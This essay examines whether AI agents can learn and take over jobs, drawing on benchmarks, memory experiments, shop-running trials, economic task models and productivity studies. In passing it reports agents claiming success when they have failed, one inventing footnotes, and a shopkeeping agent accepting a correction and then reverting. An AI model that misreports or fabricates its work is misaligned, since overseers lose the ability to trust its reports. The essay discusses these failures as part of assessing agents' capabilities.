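An agent that has found the context it needs can still fail to keep using it. *Take It From Here* (2026), which tests agents on taking over a project from its history, gives an example from Claude Opus 5.5. The agent had to describe the project's requirements as they stood before and after a new request. Its first description correctly listed eight mounting holes and an M2.5 specification among the requirements for the mechanical layout. Its second description, in the same response, left out the whole layout,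 although the request had not withdrawn any of those requirements.

More documents would not have helped there, since the agent had already written the requirement down. Text that an agent doesn't need can even make its work worse. That may be why studies disagree about whether instruction files help, since most of the notes in such a file may be irrelevant to a given task. The full requirements in SWE-CoWork, which raised the number of tests passed, were all about one assignment. If that explains the difference, companies would gain more from preparing a good brief for each large task than from writing a longer handbook, although they would have to repeat that work for every task.

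An agent can also miss something that is in the records. *Take It From Here* found that agents had difficulty choosing the relevant parts of a project's history. An agent could identify much of the right evidence and still select many irrelevant messages. Albanie's imagined agent would face a much larger version of the same problem, since it would have to work out whether each message from March still applies in June.

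Organizations can make such mistakes less likely by deleting or labeling outdated documents and naming one person responsible for each requirement. Cornelißen draws a similar lesson for product managers, that the more completely a ticket states the requirements, the less the result depends on the agent asking questions. But somebody has to know all the requirements to write them down. In a company like the one in SWE-CoWork, that person would first have to talk to six colleagues, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to do.

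We can learn very little from simulated workplaces about knowledge that nobody has recorded, because their designers have to put the necessary evidence somewhere in the invented organization. *AutoBuddy* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for always-running agents that have to discover tasks for themselves. A program generates a company with employment histories, accounts, projects and access rights, then places the agent in one employee's workspace with mail, chat, a calendar and files. The program works out the expected result, including which facts a message must contain and who should receive it, from the company's records and rules. The agent can't see the expected result, but that result follows from information in the simulation.

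In SWE-CoWork, a language model plays the agent's colleagues, and the agent has to ask them for requirements that it may find nowhere else. Someone had to put those requirements into words before the model could play the colleagues, so they only look like unrecorded knowledge. A real engineer, by contrast, may have trouble explaining how she knows that a design will cause problems. If the agent asks her for the rule, she may give an incomplete one, and neither of them will notice until the design fails.

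People who specify software have long dealt with this problem. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that what people need from a system can be tacit, ambiguous or conflicting. Interviewing people, holding workshops, watching them work and showing them prototypes all help to make those needs explicit. In one project the survey describes, researchers tested a prototype chatbot for a human-resources department using invented staff data, then interviewed people again to find out whether it met their concerns.

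Agents could do some of this. The survey includes an agent that acts as a requirements engineer and asks follow-up questions about a system's goals. Agents can also build prototypes cheaply, so a manager who can't say what she wants might look at five versions and reject four. But each round takes some of her time, and it works only if the agent comes back to ask what was wrong with the versions she rejected. In SWE-CoWork, Opus often failed to come back to a colleague who had merely asked it to wait. Watching people work is harder to arrange. An agent with access to every file could see the analyst's finished forecast, but not the two versions she abandoned because the numbers looked wrong to her.

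## Whether agents can learn a job over weeks and months

People get better at a job when last month's work improves this month's. An analyst who abandons a forecast because the numbers look wrong has probably seen similar forecasts fail, and she will use that experience on the next one too. Finding a requirement in a file or getting it from a colleague helps with one task. SWE-CoWork doesn't test whether earlier work improves later work, because it scores each assignment separately.

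An agent with a month-long horizon might still never learn a job, because it could finish one month-long project and start the next knowing nothing about the first. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes a task that takes many steps from a model that can take in a lot of text, and both from long-term memory, which keeps information available in later sessions. Most jobs are what *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls a "long-lived setting", where preferences, decisions and procedures outlast any one task.

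Engineers seem to expect this kind of growth from people but not from agents. For *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experienced engineers at a large technology company, most of whom used agents every day. The engineers expected junior developers to ask questions, pick up the team's habits and learn from code reviews. They expected agents to "perform as is", and thought any improvement would take active guidance from the user. Both juniors and agents tend to rush into a task without thinking about the consequences, which the engineers saw as a phase in juniors but a technical limitation in agents.

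One engineer wanted an agent to learn from the 1,500 code changes he had reviewed and apply the same standards to new ones. The 15 people interviewed all worked at one company, and their expectations may have been wrong even at the time.

### Patel's argument from the saxophone

Dwarkesh Patel has imagined firms copying AI workers that already have tacit knowledge, but he thinks acquiring that knowledge is the hard part. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. He rated the models about five out of ten on short tasks, such as choosing clips to post, and had no way to train them as he would an editor. "LLMs don’t get better over time the way a human would," he wrote. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as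 they practise.

Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to one student after another. A student plays until the first mistake, then leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Patel says nobody would learn this way, however good the notes became.

He grants that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them and explains what he wanted, its suggestions improve. At the end of the session, the model loses what it learned about his style.

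Patel's saxophone comparison works best for skills that people can't put into words. An agent can leave the next agent a note on which file holds a program's settings, but it can't write down a good editor's sense of when a conversation has become dull. How far Patel's argument applies to a job therefore depends on how much of the job requires such skills.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel put more weight on how specific each workplace is. A biologist had told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel answered that her laboratory would need one training project for the way it prepares slides and another for each small task after that, whereas a new employee can learn from a few corrections.

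Patel also points to AI companies' spending on training models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he thinks would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. That is weak evidence, since a company may want a product to sell in the meantime, and teaching a common skill once for every copy is cheaper than having each copy learn it. Patel accepts the point about cost for common tools, but not for the many skills that only one company needs.

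### The reply from AI companies

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when an AI could match a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei answered that a capable enough system would study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, question Patel and his staff, and use what it learned to do the job. He gave a 50% chance that this would happen within one to three years.

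Amodei said that learning from text in the context window is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term." He thought this and the broad knowledge models gain in training might be enough. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, in which one model keeps improving from its own experience, and he saw "a good chance" of success within a year or two.

Amodei's evidence came from programming. He said that customers of Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programmers are unusual because their code serves as a memory. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding his point, since by reading the code the model had learned what might take a person six months to learn. But developers in METR's 2025 trial, who used much older models, did complain that the AI lacked tacit knowledge of their projects. In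 video editing, an archive of edited videos shows which passages an editor cut, but usually not why.

Patel rated the models' choice of clips at about seven out of ten in that interview, up from five the previous June. He still hired people for the work. The improvement presumably came from newer models, not from anything the old ones had learned from him. Waiting for a better model may be a good substitute for training an employee in a skill that many customers need, but it would help less with a preference that only Patel has.

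In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says the companies train models on a huge number of tasks that a program can check, hoping to produce an agent that can learn almost anything within a session. If a context window could then hold six months of experience, the agent might not need any lasting change to the model.

Patel doubts that this training will teach everything a job requires, because it works best when thousands of copies can practise on an identical situation. A company can duplicate a code repository for each copy, but it can't rerun a court case or an election. Most events in an organization happen only once, so an agent would have to learn from very few examples. Patel calls it an open question whether enough practice elsewhere would teach an agent to do that.

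Forecasts vary widely. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032, and in December he wrote that it might take another 5 to 10 years. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In the second half of 2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* still described agents' continual learning as consisting entirely of text files and the software that feeds them to the model.

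### What survives from one task to the next

A context window keeps everything in it word for word while a session lasts. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours. Someone reading 250 words a minute for all that time would read 15 million words, or roughly 20 million tokens, which is several times what the largest current windows hold. Nobody reads all day, but recordings of meetings or screens take up far more space than text.

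A long context window is also expensive, because the company running the model has to keep everything in the window in its chips' memory. A mistaken assumption from the first day can also keep influencing the work. Amodei thinks models may get worse as the window fills because companies train them on shorter texts than users give them, and he considers longer windows an engineering problem. Patel takes the same remark as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones.

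When a context window fills up, the software around the model can replace the session with a summary. The summary records what happened but may leave out the reason for a decision. Patel says Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the explanation wasn't in the summary. More is lost with each summary. If each one kept 80% of the details an agent needed, about 41% would remain after four.

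In *How we solved the agent memory problem*, Svale reports a similar pattern at Sanity, the software company he co-founded. After three or four summaries, an agent might know that it had discussed how users log in but not know enough to continue the work. Sanity's remedy is to save a sentence or two about what happened, plus a list of the facts established. The account describes his own company's product and is not a controlled test.

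Notes in files can outlast a session, but an agent can misread the state of the work they describe. Anthropic found two such problems in long programming projects, according to *Anthropic Says It Solved The Long-running AI Agent Problem*, a VentureBeat article reprinted by RecentlyHeard. An agent might attempt too much and run out of space halfway through a feature, leaving the next session to guess what had happened. Later in the project, it might see that much of the work existed and declare the whole job done. To fix this, Anthropic had one agent set up the project and a log, and had later sessions make small additions and leave a structured update.

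A false note can do more damage than a missing one, because the agent treats it as fact in later sessions. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude played the video game Pokémon Red and recorded the wrong location for a building. Thomas explains in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that the agent kept relying on this note and returning to a route it had already tried. When Anthropic had it check its notes against the session log, it corrected the error and reached the next city, which a run without the correction never did.

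Companies can make such errors easier to repair. Anthropic's file-based memory for its Managed Agents service logs every change and lets developers restore an earlier version, according to Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents*. Several agents can share the files, which gives each agent access to the lessons the others record and to any unnoticed mistakes.

Once notes outgrow the context window, the agent needs a way to retrieve the right ones. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent system that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in the Continual-ARC benchmark. The system chose six memory entries before it saw each task, and the right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions (26%) when it was available. Pathways AI describes the opposite fault in Claude's memory, which brings up irrelevant facts from old conversations.

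Agents can also turn past successes into written procedures. Shivam reports in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* that Microsoft is adding this kind of "procedural memory" to its agent software. Dong and colleagues studied engineers' instruction files and found that some engineers had improvised something similar by requiring the agent to update a "lessons learned" file after every task or mistake.

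A procedure saves the agent from working out the steps again, but it may leave out the judgement about when to depart from them. It can also go out of date. Dou and colleagues note that repeated failures after a software change suggest a procedure is obsolete, though a single failure doesn't prove it. An agent that looks only at its current task could miss that pattern and keep blaming each failure on something else.

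Google's Dream-RSI system offers one way to test a new approach before relying on it. It records the decisions and results from an earlier search for solutions, then tests new search strategies against that record without repeating that search. This suits problems that an agent attempts thousands of times. A company that has launched a product once has much less data, and its record doesn't show what would have happened at a different price.

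Changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, comes closest to what Patel wants. The model could then use a lesson without taking up space in the window, and might apply it to situations that no note describes. But training on something new can overwrite what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, researchers have tried mixing old examples into the new training, protecting the most important weights, and adding new capacity for each skill.

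Google's Nested Learning updates different parts of a model at different speeds. In Google's tests, a prototype did better than a standard model on language and common-sense benchmarks. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results don't resolve the problem of forgetting. He also pointed out that companies trust models partly because the weights stay fixed: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that retrained every night might need new safety tests each time. If it learned something false, the mistake would be stored in its weights and couldn't be deleted like an entry in a file.

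### Experiments with and without memory

The simplest way to find out whether an agent learns is to give it a series of related tasks and compare it with a copy that has no memory of the earlier ones. Anthropic published results from such a comparison in *The components of agent memory* in November 2026. It used CL-Bench, a benchmark for continual learning, and IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* gives the average scores on questions that agents answer from a database:

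| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |

If a perfect score is 1, memory closed about 53% of the gap between each model's score and a perfect one. Anthropic reports that stronger models worked out for themselves how to examine a failure, test an explanation and save the resulting rule. This is good evidence that agents can improve without new weights, at least when the lesson is a rule that fits in a note. The averages don't show whether the agents kept improving or learned a few useful facts early and then stopped. A database also doesn't give the kind of vague feedback Patel gives his editors.

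Anthropic also compared how two models kept notes during about 10,000 steps of Pokémon Red. The file sizes come from Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), a Hungarian account of the study.

| Model | Memory files | Length of notes | Badges won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | Nearly 1 million characters | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | Just over 40,000 characters | 4 |

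Fable 5 saved plans and lessons, while Sonnet 3.7 recorded almost everything, including facts it could have read off the screen. But Fable 5 is a much stronger model and might have won more badges whichever set of notes it used. Anthropic also reported only one game for each model. To isolate the effect of the notes, Anthropic would have to give the same model both sets.

Another experiment more closely resembles a new employee learning by reading. Anthropic gave Claude about 350,000 internal documents (roughly 420 million tokens) from the software company Stainless and had it build a wiki from them. Claude did this by "dreaming", Anthropic's name for reviewing and reorganizing memory between tasks. As the number of review sessions rose from 2 to 128, the share of answers that met the required standard on a 25-question test rose from 13% to 48%. Combining the wiki with a search tool raised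 the score from 54% to 61%.

In a separate test on documents about mergers and acquisitions, Claude answered 87% of questions that required linking several sources when it used its wiki, compared with 73% when it searched the documents directly. Organizing the records evidently helps, which supports Albanie's view that they contain useful context. In the Stainless test, about two-fifths of the answers still fell short with both the wiki and search, which is less encouraging for anyone who expects an agent to learn how a company works in an afternoon. But that test had just 25 questions, and knowing how a company works is only part of doing a job there.

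Earlier gains from memory are harder to interpret. In September 2025, Anthropic reported a 39% improvement on an internal test of complex searches when it combined stored notes with automatic removal of old material from the context window. This shows that memory can help an agent get through a long task, but not that the agent would do the next task better.

### Running a shop for weeks

In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, supplied the equipment and the labour. The agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

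The shop lost money, and one episode almost directly tested whether the agent could learn from feedback. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up nearly all its customers. The agent agreed with the criticism and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A human shopkeeper could also give in to persistent customers, but the agent had apparently accepted the correction without changing how it worked.

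In its second report, in December 2025, Anthropic said the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic had moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and given it better tools for tracking customers and stock. It also made the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Anthropic found these procedures more useful than a second agent that was supposed to act as chief executive. So the business improved over several months, but the people who redesigned it did much of the learning.

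Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. In the original study, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Every model broke down in some runs, for example because the agent treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived. These breakdowns weren't clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so a longer window might not have prevented them.

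Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, simulates a full year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 at its launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Stronger models have appeared since then. Even a much higher balance would not by itself show learning, because an agent that started with a good strategy could reach it by earning the same amount every day. Comparing profits in the first and last months would be more informative, as would repeating the last month with the agent's notes removed.

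### How to tell that an agent has completed onboarding

Lorica suggests comparing an agent with an identical copy whose memory is empty at the start of each task. As familiar work comes up again, the agent with memory should make fewer mistakes, cost less and need less help. To test onboarding, the later tasks would also have to be new, since an agent could improve on repeated tasks just by saving the answers.

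The agent can also be compared with an employee who knows the project. In the earlier example, an agent with a two-hour horizon but no project context had a 50% chance of success only on tasks that take such an employee 12 minutes. If after three months it had the same chance on unfamiliar tasks from the same project that take the employee two hours, while the copy without memory was still at 12 minutes, it would have made up the whole disadvantage of being new.

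The researchers would need to measure the time staff spent correcting the agent and editing its notes, and compare it with the time a new employee requires. They should also change one of the organization's rules partway through and see whether the agent stops following the old one. None of the experiments above comes close to doing this over months.

A third copy, with no experience of the job but with full access to the organization's records, would help settle the dispute between Patel and Amodei. If it did as well as the agent that had worked there for three months, reading would have replaced learning on the job, as Amodei expects. If the experienced agent did better, its notes must have contained something the records lacked. If both did much worse than an employee with three months' experience, despite matching her on low-context tasks, Patel would have good evidence that text is a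 poor substitute for practice.

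## Whether a job can be divided into tasks for agents

Even an agent that knew an organization as well as its staff would take over only the parts of a job that somebody could hand to it. Employers usually hand over one part, such as a report or a code change, and a person keeps the rest. The labour this saves depends on how the parts affect one another and on how long it takes to brief the agent, check its work and correct its mistakes.

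### Eight tasks out of ten

Suppose an analyst produces one report in a 40-hour week by doing ten four-hour tasks, and an agent takes over eight of them.

If the tasks are separable, the value of each doesn't depend on how well the others are done. Only eight hours of the analyst's work remain on each report, so one analyst can finish five reports in the time one used to take. If clients want no more reports than before, the firm needs a fifth of its analysts. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, notes that many people picture something like this when they hear that a job is "80% exposed" to AI, although exposure scores only estimate how much of a job AI could help with.

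But a client won't pay four-fifths of the price for a report that answers the wrong question. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such jobs by multiplying the qualities of the tasks together. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of how one weak part can ruin a product, which he named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

As Imas describes it, the model assumes that a worker has a fixed number of hours and that the quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it. The firm can rent a machine that does any task at a given quality for a given price. Once the machine does a task, the worker spends no time on it.

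In the example, let a task have a quality of 1 when the analyst spends four hours on it, so that the ten tasks multiply to an output of 1. After the agent takes over eight tasks, she can spend 20 hours on each of the other two, which raises their quality to 5. If the agent's quality on each of its tasks is q, then

output = q⁸ × 5 × 5 = 25q⁸

| Agent's quality compared with the analyst's | Output compared with before |
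|---|---|
| 100% | 25 times |
| 80% | 4.2 times |
| 67% | About the same |
| 50% | A tenth |

If the tasks were separable, the firm would still get 60% of its old output for 20% of the labour, even with an agent half as good as the analyst. With complementary tasks and the same agent, the firm gets a tenth of its old output, even though the analyst works all 40 hours.

When the agent is good, the analyst's two remaining tasks limit what the firm can produce. Making the agent faster adds nothing, but a 10% improvement in either of her tasks adds 10% to a much larger output. Her time becomes more valuable, so her pay may rise. The factor of 25 is unrealistic because spending five times as long on a task rarely makes the result five times as good. If quality rose with the square root of the time spent, output would grow fivefold.

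Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace. They also show that a firm may automate several tasks at once even if machines improve gradually, because automating one task changes the return on automating the others.

Higher pay in an occupation doesn't guarantee more jobs in it. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new tool lets each make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. If cheaper calculators attract more than ten times as many buyers, the firm hires more workers.

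The model also has a less comforting implication for workers, which is that a firm gains more from automating the last task in a job than the earlier ones. Suppose automating any one task costs a firm $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that need a person, the firm still has to employ someone afterwards, but if that task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole salary. One of Imas's readers inferred that workers in such jobs could become steadily more valuable and then lose their jobs almost overnight.

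### What holds a job together

In the example, the agent could take eight tasks and leave two. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models the cost of separating tasks in this way. In the model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do that one alone while the person does the other. If separating the tasks costs little, the job is a weak bundle, and AI takes over one task and leaves the person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, where separation costs more, AI improves the work, but the person still does the whole job and keeps more of the revenue.

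In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives three reasons why the tasks in a job might be hard to separate. An employer may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need, as when a routine service call uncovers a difficult problem. Doing one task may make a person better at another. When several people or machines contribute to one result, it may be hard to tell whose work caused a failure.

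Splitting a job between AI and people can add more work than it saves. A Chinese customer-service company had spent two years using an AI model made for its field, but still needed human agents because they were better at noticing what a customer had not said outright. A senior manager told Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu that separating the routine parts of the job from the delicate ones would require too many switches between AI and people.

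Travel agents illustrate both kinds of bundle. Online booking separated the search for flights and hotels from the rest of the job, and employment fell more than 60% from its peak around 2000. The remaining agents plan expensive trips and charge for their advice. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano infers from this that the surviving work became more valuable. However, the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left and nobody else had earned more.

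Missing context can be part of what makes a bundle strong. Garicano says that a radiologist who has talked to a patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. If the notes record what the patient said, a hospital could weaken the bundle by giving them to an agent. But the agent would still lack anything the radiologist noticed and didn't write down, just as an agent answering an email lacks what was said in a conversation it didn't hear.

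In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) argues that automation splits a job when the machine connects to other work in a standard way, but can widen a job when operating the machine requires the jobholder's knowledge. An engineer who has to explain an old codebase to an agent before each task might therefore end up supervising work that two colleagues used to do. By the same reasoning, an agent that could find this context itself would make her job easier to divide.

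### Briefing and checking

Gans and Goldfarb assume that a worker spends no time on a task once a machine does it. With current agents, she has to describe the task, read the result and sometimes redo the work. Suppose the analyst needs 30 minutes to brief the agent on each of its eight tasks and 30 minutes to check each result, and redoes every failed task by hand in the usual four hours.

| Agent's success rate | Analyst's hours per report | Labour saved |
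|---|---|---|
| No briefing, checking or failures | 8 | 80% |
| 100% | 16 | 60% |
| 80% | 22.4 | 44% |
| 50% | 32 | 20% |
| 25% | 40 | None |

An agent with a four-hour time horizon would be in the 50% row, if its horizon carried over to these tasks. It could attempt 80% of the job but would save only 20% of the labour. The calculation also assumes that the analyst notices every failure, which is optimistic because agents often report success when they have failed.

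*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If an agent does the three middle steps in a row, the data scientist could save time by checking only the draft. The paper calls such a run of steps a chain, and assumes that checking a chain takes the same effort however many steps it contains.

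In a simplified example, three consecutive steps take a person 40 minutes each, or two hours in total, and checking takes 30 minutes. If a check finds a mistake, the agent repeats whatever it did since the last check.

| Agent's success rate per step | Checking time if she checks every step | Checking time if she checks only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 min | 240 min |
| 60% | 150 min | 139 min |
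| 70% | 129 min | 87 min |
| 90% | 100 min | 41 min |

Below a success rate of about 63%, the data scientist is better off doing all three steps by hand. An improvement from 50% to 60% therefore saves her no time, while one from 60% to 70% saves more than half an hour. This is why Demirer and colleagues expect the benefits of better AI to come in jumps.

Chaining can also give the agent steps that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist could do the middle step herself in ten minutes. At a 90% success rate, interrupting the agent to do it would take her 77 minutes in total, because she would have to check the agent's work both before and after her step. Leaving all three steps to the agent would take her 41 minutes.

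The weakest assumption here is that checking takes the same amount of time however long the chain is. A reader who doesn't know where a report's data came from can judge whether it is clear but not whether it is right. If she has to go back through the agent's sources and analysis, a longer chain takes longer to check, and much of the saving disappears.

Demirer and colleagues found patterns in data that fit their model. They combined human ratings of which tasks AI can do with Anthropic's records of what people use AI for, then put the tasks in the order people normally do them. Tasks done with AI tended to come in consecutive runs. Among similar tasks, those with neighbours that involved AI were more likely to involve it too, and AI did less of the work where suitable tasks were scattered. For most occupations, however, a language model had to supply the order of the tasks. The patterns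 may also arise because neighbouring tasks share some feature that makes them easy for AI, such as access to the same software, and not because grouping them reduces the number of checks.

### Handing work over and answering for it

A firm could reduce the human work further by having one agent brief and check another. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that this creates its own problems, since agents have to preserve context at every handover. An agent that plans a project must pass on enough for another to carry it out, and a third needs enough evidence to review the result. Agents lose details in these handovers and may treat a short summary as a complete account.

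Liu compared seven ways of organizing agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and also examined runs with real models. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handovers and extra checking, while those in which agents shared a lasting record of the work did better. The simulations can show how handovers and checking might worsen results, but not how large the effect is in real companies.

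Some responsibilities also continue after a task is finished. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that ends when an agent delivers its result from work that stays open because somebody must approve it or because later events may require changes. One benchmark for phone agents counts sending a message as complete when the message is in the phone's database, but a sales representative who messages a customer is also responsible for handling the reply.

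Someone must also answer for mistakes. An accountant who signs an audit can be held legally liable if it is wrong, and Garicano argues that banks, regulators and clients need someone in that position. A manager who settles a dispute between two departments has to face the losing side afterwards. Garicano doesn't rule out agents being accountable in these ways, but says they would need equivalents of professional licensing and company registration, which took centuries to develop for people.

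A longer time horizon does not create those institutions. But a firm is already responsible for what its software does, and one accountant might sign many more audits if agents prepared them, though the number she could responsibly sign would depend on how long she took to check each one. Accountability may therefore preserve a role even if fewer people are employed in it.

### Redrawing jobs around agents

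So far, the analyst's job has changed only by losing some tasks to the agent. Firms can also change which jobs they have. Demirer and colleagues distinguish the short run, when a firm can choose only where to use AI, from the long run, when it can also move tasks between jobs. Broad jobs cost more because each worker needs more skills, but narrow jobs require more handovers.

Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives an example from radiology. If AI reads the images, a hospital could have its radiologists monitor the AI in addition to advising other doctors, or it could divide the work between a senior clinician and a specialist who monitors the model. The skills that used to earn a radiologist's salary might matter little in either arrangement, and a forecast based on the old job would not account for this change.

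The best experimental evidence comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a study of 515 fast-growing startups. Firms that were told how others had reorganized production around AI found 44% more uses for it than firms that were not, especially in product development. Not knowing how to rearrange the work was evidently an obstacle for many firms that could already use AI.

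Observational studies of young firms had similar findings. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, report that AI-native firms have hierarchies about half a seniority level flatter than those of other firms, but comparable valuations. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a study of nearly 95,000 US startups found that those most exposed to generative AI cut employment by about 8% after ChatGPT launched, while their output rose.

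These firms had an easier task than most employers because a startup can design its first jobs around agents, while a bank has to change existing jobs and may have to persuade the people who hold them. A valuation also reflects what investors expect a firm to earn, so it doesn't show that agents are doing the work of the missing managers. Kim and Koning attribute much of the difference to building AI into the product a firm sells, which is different from giving agents its employees' tasks.

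In Gans's model of task bundling, when technology improves smoothly, a firm gains mainly from the better technology and saves little more by redrawing the boundaries between jobs. The exceptions are changes that remove a whole job or let a firm connect a machine in a standard way. This suggests that reorganization would matter most when agents can run a long chain of tasks alone, and least while staff still have to explain each task to them.

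### Epoch's test on its own staff

Economic models have to assume how good an agent is at each task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) reported a simple test. A staff member chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get agents to do it. He counted a task as done only if he would have used the result.

| Task | What happened | When he gave even odds of success |
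|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | Claude Code made a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied survey data | Claude Opus 4.5 left so many small errors that he preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to a newsletter service and Epoch's website | Claude struggled to copy the text; ChatGPT Atlas copied it to the newsletter service but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

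The article shows that an employer could pay for a realistic briefing, including detailed feedback, and still get nothing usable. Claude had the data, links to earlier articles and two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments. It added the graphs and links the writer asked for, but new problems appeared. He blamed Claude's weak data analysis and graphs, and its limited knowledge of his preferences.

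A task that is easy for an employee may also be a poor choice for an agent. Moving the article takes a person about two hours of tedious work, while the website would take someone who knew the model several days. Yet the writer expected agents to be able to do the website before they could move the article. The obvious way to divide this job, giving the chores to an agent and the demanding work to a person, would have failed.

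This was one person's judgement of a few attempts, and he acknowledged that he could have done more to help the agents. The models are also out of date. His forecast for the website partly assumed that horizons would reach about a day by the end of 2026. The reported horizon for the best models in November was about a work week, so his date may be too late. But when Hong tested six newer models on real Epoch tasks later in the year, none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

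Even if agents learn all three tasks, the writer doesn't expect to lose his job at that point. He gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If Claude wrote better questions, the quality of an episode would depend more on the interviewer's ability to follow up on an unexpected answer. Nobody had listed this as a separate task, because the interviewer did it while doing the other tasks. He therefore thinks forecasts that reduce a job to a few known tasks will predict automation too early.

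### A company that asked for twice as much code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the project.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. It compares each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and uses colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to account for other changes at the company. Early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect.

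The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, doubling after roughly nine months. The increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces, since pull requests became larger. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of it.

The work moved to the reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to reverse or fix stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but there were more changes overall and therefore more faulty ones. These measures count only the faults that someone noticed, and they wouldn't show whether the remaining engineers still understood the code.

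Doubling an experienced workforce's output of pull requests is a large gain, and it counts against the view that agents are of little use in real jobs. But the company placed no limits on spending for AI tools and was unusually keen on them, so He and colleagues treat the result as closer to an upper bound than an average. The developers also decided for themselves when to adopt AI and how much to use it, which makes the exact effect uncertain. Pull requests are also an intermediate product, because customers benefit only when the company releases something.

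In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work nearer to the point where it reaches customers. They used public records and Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

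| What they counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

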